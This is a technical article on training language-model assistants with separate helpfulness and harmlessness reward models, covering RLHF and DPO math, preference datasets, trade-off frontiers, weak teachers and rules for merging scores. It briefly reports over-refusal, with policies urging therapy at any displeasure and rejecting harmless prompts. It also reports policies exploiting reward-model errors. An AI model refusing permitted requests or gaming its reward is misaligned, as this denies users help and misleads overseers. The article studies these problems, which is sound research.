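# Combining separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models or policies to trace the trade-off between them

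## Two objectives, two teachers and the frontier between them

Developers usually train language-model assistants to be helpful, which means doing what the user asked clearly and completely, and harmless, which means not assisting or encouraging harm. The common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing pairs of responses. Developers use those comparisons to train a *reward model*, which can score any response, and then adjust the language model until its responses score higher. According to Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, standard practice is generally to train a single reward model for both goals or to combine the outputs of two with a heuristic.

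A *specialist* is a reward model or language model trained only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness. A developer who has one of each can shift the balance between the two goals without collecting new comparisons. It is less clear whether this helps, especially when the specialists are weaker than the model they are meant to train. Can training a stronger student on a mixture of weak specialists produce trade-offs that training it on any single one would not?

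### One request, two orderings

Suppose a user writes that they are locked out and asks how to open a pin-tumbler lock without the key. Most people who ask this have lost a key, and a few are burglars. An assistant might refuse, give full picking instructions including which tools to use, or explain in outline why such locks can be picked and suggest contacting the landlord or a locksmith.

A rater who cares only about helpfulness ranks the instructions first, the outline second and the refusal last, while one who cares only about harmlessness ranks them in the opposite order. Both rankings are correct by their own criterion, but neither puts the outline first, though it may well be the answer a sensible assistant should give.

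*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. For the question "How to become a serial killer", the fuller response wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness. The conflict also shows up in aggregate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward models trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. A reward model that had learned nothing about the second goal would have an accuracy near 50%, so a much lower accuracy means that the features that earn a high score for one goal tend to lose comparisons for the other.

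### From comparisons to a trained policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, minimising

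$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss depends only on differences between reward scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that shifting the reward by any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. So a helpfulness score of 3 means nothing by itself, and the zero points of two reward models are unrelated.

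The *policy* is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. RLHF looks for the policy with the best average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which this stage of training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

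KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective rearranges into

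$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$: the reference model, with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$.

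In the lock example, with made-up numbers, the reference model refuses 30% of the time, gives full instructions 50% of the time and gives the outline 20% of the time. A helpfulness specialist scores these responses 0, 2 and 1. At $\beta = 4$, the optimum moves only a little, to about 22%, 60% and 19%. At $\beta = 1$, it moves to 7%, 81% and 12%. For a harmlessness specialist with scores of 2, 0 and 1, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ is 68%, 15% and 17%. At $\beta = 1$, both specialists give the outline less often than the reference model does.

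Lowering $\beta$ therefore strengthens training, and each specialist traces a path as $\beta$ changes. Real training only approximates the formula. Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. If so, the length of training presumably did more than the penalty to determine how far their policies moved from their starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts the formula to write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can fit the policy directly to preference pairs. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty still applies implicitly through the reference model.

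### Where separate labels come from

Specialists need comparisons that keep the two goals apart. Two families of public data supply them, and they do so in different ways.

HH-RLHF, from the AI developer Anthropic, is the dataset used in the paper by Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpful subset, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful response. For the harmless subset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response, which developers then treat as the rejected one. The workers produced about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons over three rounds.

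No pair in this design carries both labels, so a difference between the two reward models trained on these data may reflect the difference in prompts as much as the difference in goals. The conversations in the harmless subset also drift toward the worse response, so the data contain few examples of a good answer to a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues believed that a flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score on those prompts, and recommended that others collect the *better* response instead.

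*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collects separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgements on the same pairs of answers. Alpaca-7B answered provocative questions, and crowdworkers first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, always placing safe answers above unsafe ones on harmlessness. The larger release has 361,903 comparisons for each goal. Its successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 166,800 preference items on answers from three Alpaca models. It adds a third kind of label to the shared pairs, a single overall preference in which the annotator has already traded one goal against the other.

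BeaverTails labels each pair of answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a researcher can see where the two goals conflict. But its questions come from red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful output, so a "helpful" answer is often a complete answer to a question nobody should answer. A helpfulness specialist trained on BeaverTails therefore learns a narrower and more dangerous kind of helpfulness than one trained on HH-RLHF.

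The labels in both families are also noisy, so even a large reward model trained on them is an imperfect teacher. BeaverTails annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

### Dominance, frontier and hypervolume

Each policy can be plotted as a point using its average helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but comparing policies on two scores requires a definition of "better". *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the standard one. A policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *trade-off frontier*, or Pareto front, consists of the attainable policies that no other attainable policy dominates. Along this frontier, a more helpful policy is always less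 harmless.

Researchers often summarize a frontier with one number, the hypervolume. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the volume that the frontier points dominate, bounded by a chosen reference point; with two objectives, this volume is an area.

Suppose three policies are scored from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. A helpful specialist scores (8, 2), a harmless specialist (2, 8) and a mixed policy (4, 5). None of the three dominates another, so all three are on the frontier of this set. Measured from (0, 0), the two specialists cover an area of 16 + 16 − 4 = 28, and adding the mixed policy raises it to 34. A fourth policy at (3, 4) would add no area, because the mixed policy dominates it.

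An increase from 28 to 34 looks like success, and it isn't. Suppose the developer skips the mixing altogether and, for each prompt, flips a coin to decide which specialist answers. Averages are linear, so if the helpful specialist answers a share $p$ of the prompts, the result is

$$p\,(8,2) + (1-p)\,(2,8) = (2+6p,\; 8-6p).$$

This *randomised mixture* covers the straight line between the two specialists. At $p = 0.5$ it reaches (5, 5), which dominates the mixed policy at (4, 5). The mixed policy appeared to be a gain because it was compared only with the two specialists, not with mixtures of them, which need no further training.

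A mixed policy at (6, 5), however, would lie above the line. The table gives the areas with and without coin flips among the listed policies.

| Policies | Isolated points | With coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 28 | 46 |
| Specialists and (4, 5) | 34 | 46 |
| Specialists and (6, 5) | 40 | 49 |

The comparison has to allow coin flips on both sides or on neither. Otherwise it can hide a real improvement, as comparing 40 with 46 would, or show a false one, as comparing 34 with 28 does.

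Another weakness of hypervolume is that it depends on the scale of each reward and on the reference point. By the usual convention, a larger value is better, and *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) says the metric is popular because it respects dominance. Some work on language models reverses this convention. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) measures the area between the frontier and an ideal point, so a lower value is better.

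### Weak teachers and a strong student

Nothing so far requires the teachers to be weak. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) ran the standard experiment on weak teachers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know what happens when humans must supervise models more capable than themselves. As an analogy, they used a small model in place of the human.

They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and recorded its accuracy, the weak performance. That model then labelled fresh examples, mistakes included, and they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. This is the strong student. Finally they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

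$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 0.6 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copies its teacher recovers none of it.

On language-understanding benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% with an added loss term that rewards confident predictions. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the student already having good internal representations of the task, which the weak labels only need to draw out. Transfer was particularly poor in reward modelling, the task closest to the present subject, where even their best methods were far from closing the gap. They also warn that the analogy may make the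 method look better than it is, because the student's pretraining text already contains plenty of human-level work.

If the weak teacher is a reward model, a student trained against its scores can also learn to exploit its errors. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained policies against one of them, and scored the policies with both. The two scores agreed early in training but later diverged, which suggests that the policies were exploiting errors specific to the reward model that trained them. Larger reward models were more robust to this. The scores that place a student on the plane therefore must not come from the weak teachers that trained it.

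Burns and colleagues worked with one score at a time. With two objectives, the ceiling is a frontier, so there is no single gap to recover. A student could close most of the gap on helpfulness while getting worse on harmlessness. Most experiments that combine two teachers use teachers as large as the student, so applying their results to weak teachers is an extrapolation.

### What the mixture has to beat

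Three comparisons, all using the same student model, make the central question precise. The "specialists" are strong students, each trained by one weak teacher.

(a) *Either specialist alone, at any training strength.* The mixed result should reach a point that no checkpoint of either specialist dominates, at any value of $\beta$. Comparing it with only the final checkpoints is too easy a test, because a lightly trained helpful specialist may keep much of the reference model's caution.

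(b) With *one joint teacher*, a single reward model or labeller learns from the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the student learns from that teacher. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes policies of this kind, which were trained on both sets of Anthropic's data and were significantly more harmless than policies trained on helpfulness alone. For a fair test, the joint teacher should have the same size and labels as the two specialised teachers, and the experimenter should be free to vary the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data in the pool.

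(c) The mixed result should beat *a randomised mixture of the two specialists*, which means lying above the straight line between their scores. In the example, (4, 5) fails this test, although it can pass the test against the specialists alone.

The published evidence for (b) compares training runs that differed in more than their labels. Ji, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned three Alpaca models with separate labels and with single overall labels. Against their starting models, those trained on separate labels won 87–88% of comparisons on helpfulness and 87–94% on harmlessness, while those trained on single labels won 81–84% and 86–89%. But the runs with separate labels also used a different algorithm, which adjusts the balance between the goals during training, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the labels.

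People might object to deploying the coin flip in (c) because the assistant could refuse the lock question on Monday and answer it in full on Tuesday, even if its average scores are good. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* makes a similar point about medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice of treatment. This inconsistency is a good reason to prefer a consistent policy at the same point on the plane, but it does not justify a mixing method that lands below the line, since such a method gives up helpfulness or harmlessness to gain consistency.

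### Four places to combine teachers

Developers can bring two teachers together at four points in the process:

- In the scores, they merge the outputs of two reward models into one number and train a policy on it; when the number is a weighted sum this is multi-objective RLHF, which needs a new training run for every weighting.
- In the weights, they fine-tune one policy per objective from the same starting model and average the parameters, a method known as weight interpolation or, after Rame and colleagues, a rewarded soup.
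- In the next-token probabilities, they keep both specialist policies intact and choose each token from a weighted combination of their predictions, which is multi-objective decoding.
- In the labels, they let each teacher judge candidate responses, merge the judgements into one training set and fine-tune the student on that.

A large student can easily learn from a small teacher's scores and labels, but their parameters cannot be averaged, because averaging requires networks of identical shape. A weak teacher can therefore contribute to a model soup only indirectly, by training a strong specialist whose parameters go into the average.

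## What one reward model loses when it learns both objectives

Every method of combining teachers requires two, which cost more to train and run than one. A developer could instead pool the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and train a single joint reward model. Separate reward models are worth the extra cost only if they keep something that the joint model loses.

It can lose something for two quite different reasons. The first is contradictory labels. Suppose the pool compares the full lock-picking instructions with the refusal many times. A share $q$ of the labels, the helpfulness ones, favours the instructions, and the rest favour the refusal. If $\Delta$ is the score of the instructions minus the score of the refusal, the expected loss on this pair is

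$$-\,q\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, or $\Delta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With equal shares the gap is zero. The same holds for the outline against either of the other answers, so the joint model ends up giving all three the same score. A bigger network would not help, because a single score cannot put the same two answers in both orders.

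The second reason is limited capacity. HH-RLHF never labels a pair for both goals, so a large enough network could in principle fit all the data by scoring refusals high on dangerous prompts and full answers high on ordinary ones. A small network may not separate the two patterns, and then learning one damages the other. This problem is called interference, and it might shrink as models grow. Experiments on HH-RLHF can measure only this problem, not the first.

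### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared specialist reward models, each trained on one objective, with joint models trained on both. They started from six pretrained language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, none above 1.7 billion parameters. From each they trained a helpful, a harmless and a mixed reward model on the matching parts of HH-RLHF. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models, and tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer above one or more worse ones.

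Their main measure is *behavioural retention*. If $C$ is the set of items that a reward model gets right, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}})|}{|C_{\text{helpful}} \cup C_{\text{harmless}}|}.$$

It is the share of items solved by at least one specialist that the mixed model also solves. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. The table shows selected results, with accuracies in percent averaged over all backbones and seeds. The last two rows average over tasks.

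| Test | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard (ordinary instructions) | 96 | 16 | 94 | 0.96 |
| LLMBar Neighbor (adversarial) | 23 | 74 | 21 | 0.24 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 21 | 37 | 19 | 0.25 |
| Refusals Offensive | 19 | 99 | 87 | 0.87 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 0 | 96 | 42 | 0.43 |
| Do Not Answer | 11 | 89 | 31 | 0.33 |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 12 | 99 | 86 | 0.86 |
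| XSTest Should Respond | 91 | 6 | 64 | 0.68 |
| All 17 helpfulness tasks | 51 | 44 | 50 | 0.57 |
| All 8 harmlessness tasks | 31 | 71 | 61 | 0.62 |

Retention is high for ordinary instruction-following and some plain refusals, but low on tests where the worse answer looks good on the surface. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behaviour but degrades finer behaviour.

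However, retention is a strict standard. When the specialists disagree about a pair of answers, one of them must be right, so missing that pair always lowers the mixed model's retention. Even an exact copy of the helpful specialist would retain at most 0.32 on LLMBar Neighbor, because the harmless specialist alone solves 74% of the items there. The mixed model's 0.24 mostly reflects the helpful specialist's mistakes. No real teacher solves everything that either specialist solves, since it would need a way to pick the right specialist for each item.

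The loss looks smaller in the plain accuracies. The mixed model is only one point behind the helpful specialist on helpfulness, but ten points behind the harmless specialist on harmlessness. It also easily passes the coin-flip test. If a developer picked a specialist at random to judge each item, with the odds set to match the mixed model's 50% accuracy on helpfulness, accuracy on harmlessness would be about 36%, compared with the mixed model's 61%.

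Joint training also pulled scores closer to zero than the specialists' scores, even where the mixed models ranked the answers correctly. Bai and colleagues found a similar effect in 2022. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident, meaning that the higher-scoring answer won more often than the score gap predicted.

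How much this matters depends on whether the shrinkage is uniform. In the formula for the optimal policy, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a developer can undo uniform shrinkage by lowering $\beta$. If the gaps shrink more on dangerous prompts than on ordinary ones, the balance between the goals shifts, and changing $\beta$ cannot correct this.

### What the specialists get wrong

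Specialists did not always score highest in their own area. XSTest includes prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A good assistant answers these, and the benchmark counts them under safety. The helpful specialist got 91% of them right, while the harmless specialist got 6%. On XSTest's truly harmful prompts, the helpful specialist got 12% right and the harmless specialist 99%.

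Averaged over the two halves of XSTest, the helpful specialist scores 51% and the harmless one 52%, which is no better than guessing. Whatever the prompt, the helpful one nearly always scores the answer higher, and the harmless one the refusal. The mixed model averages 75% because it has learned, imperfectly, when to refuse, which neither specialist's rankings show any sign of.

This is the best argument for a joint reward model in these data, although accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. The harmlessness model might score a refusal far above a helpful answer for the bomb request, but only slightly above one for the frozen program. Adding the separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores could then sort the prompts correctly, if the method of combining them preserves those margins.

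In the other exception, the harmless specialist beat the helpful one on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which contain a correct answer and one that looks helpful but doesn't follow the instruction. The harmless specialist scored between 64% and 74% on the four sets of pairs, and the helpful specialist between 21% and 41%. The harmless specialist also did better on Focus and, by only a few points, on factuality and following precise instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers.

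A simpler explanation may be that the harmless specialist just marks down answers that look full and helpful. This would lead it to fail AlpacaEval Hard, where it scored only 16% and so usually preferred the worse answer to an ordinary request. It would also lead it to succeed on LLMBar, where the answers that look full and helpful are the wrong ones. If so, the harmless specialist has no special ability to detect deception that a student could learn.

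### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the source of the interference in the networks' neurons. They ranked each specialist's neurons by average activation on its own kind of data and kept the top tenth. The helpful and harmless lists overlapped by about 50%, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons on either list. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, so chance would produce more than half of the observed overlap.

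Tanwar and Atanasova then *ablated* the listed neurons by setting their activations to zero. The harmless specialist lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpful specialist lost 7 points on helpfulness and gained about 5 on harmlessness. They infer that these neurons promote one objective and hold back the other.

The drops in performance after ablation show that the neurons matter, but the gains are weak evidence that the neurons suppress anything. On RewardBench, one of the three benchmarks, each item is a choice between two answers, so random scores would give about 50% accuracy. Nearly every ablation result there moved toward 50%. The helpful specialist fell from 96% to 74% on AlpacaEval Hard and rose from 23% to 31% on LLMBar Neighbor. Any damage that made its scores more random would also lower the first result and raise the second.

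Ablating neurons within the mixed model gives a clearer contrast. Removing the neurons on both lists lowered its performance by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing those on only one list never lowered it by more than about 1 point. The mixed model therefore depends heavily on the shared neurons, but they could be encoding something necessary for both goals, such as the general meaning of the text.

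*Activation patching* distinguishes between these possibilities. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the activations of the mixed model's shared neurons with those from the helpful specialist, then repeated this with the harmless specialist. If the neurons carry common information, both replacements should move the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction. They scored each comparison +1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 if neither replacement had an effect.

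On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, while randomly chosen neurons and neurons on only one list both averaged +0.375. If no comparison scored zero, −0.50 means that the two replacements had opposite effects in three out of four comparisons. The conflict therefore seems specific to the shared neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.04 and their random control +0.09, a difference too small to show much. This fits with the mixed models losing accuracy mainly on harmlessness.

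Two separate reward models share no neurons, so they cannot interfere with each other in this way. The goals still conflict, but the conflict now arises when the developer combines the two scores, so the developer can see it and adjust the trade-off.

### Does the loss shrink with size?

Bai and colleagues were the first to report that a larger reward model might lose less when it learns both objectives. They trained reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 42,000 comparisons, and varied the share of helpfulness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. On the mixtures between those extremes, larger models did better on both objectives and depended less on the mixture.

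In a second test, Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by a weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a mixed reward model may first classify the prompt and then score the answer accordingly, and that larger models are better at classifying the prompt. Adding comparisons of text summaries to the training data did not reduce the accuracy of large reward models, so the difficulty comes from these two goals in particular and not from learning a second task.

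Tanwar and Atanasova's results allow a more direct test. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, with each specialist tested on comparisons for its own objective. The shortfall is the two specialists' average accuracy minus the mixed model's accuracy.

| Backbone | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4.0 |
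| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 5.9 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the shortfall nearly disappears as the models get larger. GPT-2 shows no such trend, though results for the large mixed model varied far more between seeds than any others in the table. Together with Bai and colleagues' work, these results make it likely that interference between the objectives shrinks with model size, at least on data like the training data.

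The mixed SmolLM2-1.7B model comes close to the harmless specialist of the same size on held-out comparisons but falls far behind it on outside tests. It scored 69% on Refusals Dangerous and 41% on Do Not Answer, against nearly 100% and 92% for the specialist. These gaps of 31 and 50 points were smaller than the 69 and 68 points at 135 million parameters.

### Larger reward models

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models on prompts from real users in 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. Some were ordinary reward models, and others were chatbots, such as GPT-4o, asked to compare answers. In the harder version of the test, a model had to rank the best answer above every other candidate. Among ten top models, the rankings on helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard for a reward model to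 judge both well.

The correlation depends on which models they included. Calculated the same way from their published scores for all 19 models, it is about +0.55, so models that judge helpfulness well tend to judge harmlessness well too. Selecting only top performers can by itself produce a negative correlation, because a model that is mediocre on one goal is selected only if it is very good at the other. Zhou and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes give neutral verdicts on harmful content because of their own safety policies. This may explain part of the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first on helpfulness and twelfth on harmlessness.

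These rankings also show no clear benefit from size. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version on both goals. But the 19 models differ in training data and methods as well as size, so the benchmark cannot isolate interference as the experiments on HH-RLHF do.

A possible compromise is one network with two output heads. *Pragma-VL* (2026) describes a reward model with parallel heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, built on a 7-billion-parameter model for text and images. Two heads solve the problem of contradictory labels, because each can rank the same answers in its own order. But the heads share nearly all of the network, so the two objectives could still interfere with each other. Measuring that interference would require two separate 7-billion-parameter models, trained on the same labels, for comparison. ArmoRM-8B, the multi-objective model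 in the *RMB* tests, ranked eighth on helpfulness and fourteenth on harmlessness, but it is poor evidence about this interference because Zhou and colleagues describe its objectives, such as correctness and verbosity, as aspects of a single goal.

Some developers keep the two objectives separate even with large models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs and a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a 70-billion-parameter model to score helpfulness and an 8-billion-parameter model to score safety. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) recommends separate rewards for safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless prompts, instead of a single preference reward.

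These choices are weak evidence of interference in large models, since separation has other advantages. A developer can use different kinds of labels for each goal, or less computation for the easier one, and can change the balance between them more easily. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies urged users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure, which they attributed to over-optimizing for harmlessness. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. With separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores, they could have adjusted the relative weight of the two instead.

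### Small teachers

The case for separate reward models is strongest when the teachers are small, and small teachers also matter most for weak supervision. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a teacher at GPT-2's level. Tanwar and Atanasova tested GPT-2 as one of their two model families, so their results apply closely to weak teachers of that kind, though they measured the teachers' accuracy and did not train any students.

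Specialists can outscore a mixed model that has more parameters than they do combined. Two SmolLM2-135M specialists, with 270 million parameters in total, score 70.3% and 70.6% on their own held-out comparisons, while a single mixed model with 360 million parameters scores 68.5%. But this test gives each specialist only its own kind of prompt, as if the prompts had been sorted in advance. During training, a student sends both kinds of prompt to its teachers, and the XSTest results suggest that small specialists are bad at telling the two kinds apart.

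## Rules for turning two scores into one training signal

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so a developer with two specialist reward models has to merge their scores. The simplest rule is to add them. Other rules change the sum so that a very good score on one goal cannot make up for a very bad score on the other. Most of these rules need a fixed threshold at which a response counts as safe or good enough, and preference comparisons do not provide one.

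The lock request can serve as a test case, with the same made-up scores as before. The full instructions score 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, the outline 1 and 1, and the refusal 0 and 2. The reference model gives these answers 50%, 20% and 30% of the time.

### The weighted sum and its units

With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is

$$r = w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{safe}},$$

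where $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the harmlessness score. At $w = 0.5$ all three answers score 1, and training changes nothing. With a higher weight the full instructions score highest, and with a lower one the refusal does. The outline never comes first, for geometric reasons that the next section explains.

The weight means little unless the two reward models score in comparable units. Suppose the harmlessness model spreads its scores three times as widely, giving the answers 0, 3 and 6. At $w = 0.5$ the totals are now 1, 2 and 3, so the refusal scores highest. The developer has chosen equal weights but is effectively training with 25% on helpfulness and 75% on harmlessness. Adding a constant to either model's scores, however, doesn't change the optimal policy in a plain sum.

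The Bradley–Terry model offers a possible common unit because it converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. A reward model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often raters actually do. A developer can check this on held-out comparisons and rescale the scores if necessary.

Even calibrated gaps measure how reliably raters agree, not how much the difference matters. If nearly all raters agree that adding a mild insult makes an answer less harmless, the gap is large, but if they are split over whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, the gap is small. Calibration also changes how much each teacher influences the sum. A weak reward model, once calibrated, predicts probabilities near 50%, so its gaps are small and it has little effect.

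Using one weight for all prompts causes a further problem. Let $\Delta_{\text{help}}$ be the full answer's lead over the refusal on helpfulness, and $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ the refusal's lead on harmlessness. The refusal wins when

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{safe}}}{\Delta_{\text{help}}} > \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

A single weight therefore works only if this ratio is above the cutoff on every dangerous prompt and below it on every ordinary one. The small specialists' rankings on XSTest did not separate the two kinds of prompt, so any separation in the sum would have to come from their margins.

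The best weight can also depend on how the developer optimises the score. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A weight of 0.5 worked best when they sampled many responses and kept the one with the highest score, while 0.6 worked best when they trained the same model with reinforcement learning.

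### Making a sum behave like "and"

Wang and colleagues object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on the other. They aim instead for answers that are good on both goals, and they count an answer as good on a goal if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers the answer is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score.

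They then assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one goal is independent of the judgement on the other. The probability of being good on both is then the product of the two probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u = \log\sigma\big(r_{\text{help}} - r^{\text{ref}}_{\text{help}}\big) + \log\sigma\big(r_{\text{safe}} - r^{\text{ref}}_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

When $u$ is the reward, the optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability that the response is good on both goals.

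Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each goal. The second has a 45% chance on one goal and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the first answer has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both goals, and the second has a 45% chance. At $\beta = 1$, the transformed sum therefore raises the first by a factor of 1.8 relative to the second.

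In the lock example, suppose both reference scores are 1, the same as the outline's scores. The outline is then good on both goals with probability 25%, compared with about 20% each for the full instructions and the refusal. The optimal policy gives the outline 24% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 40% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$, where it gives the outline more often than either alternative. With the equally weighted plain sum, the outline's share stays at 20% however small $\beta$ is.

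The transform also flattens out above the reference. Once an answer matches the reference on helpfulness, further improvement can add at most $\log 2$ (about 0.69). Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as likely under raw scores at $\beta = 1$, but only about 1% more likely under the transform. This should be useful with weak teachers, which are unlikely to distinguish two such answers.

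The drawback is that the zero point of each score now matters, because a curved function gives different results when the scores shift, and comparison data don't determine where zero should be. In tests on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues found that applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made training worse, while subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. They estimated the references by sampling 64 responses per prompt from the starting model. The references also replace the weights in setting the balance between goals, because a lower reference for one goal makes that goal easier to satisfy and shifts training toward the other.

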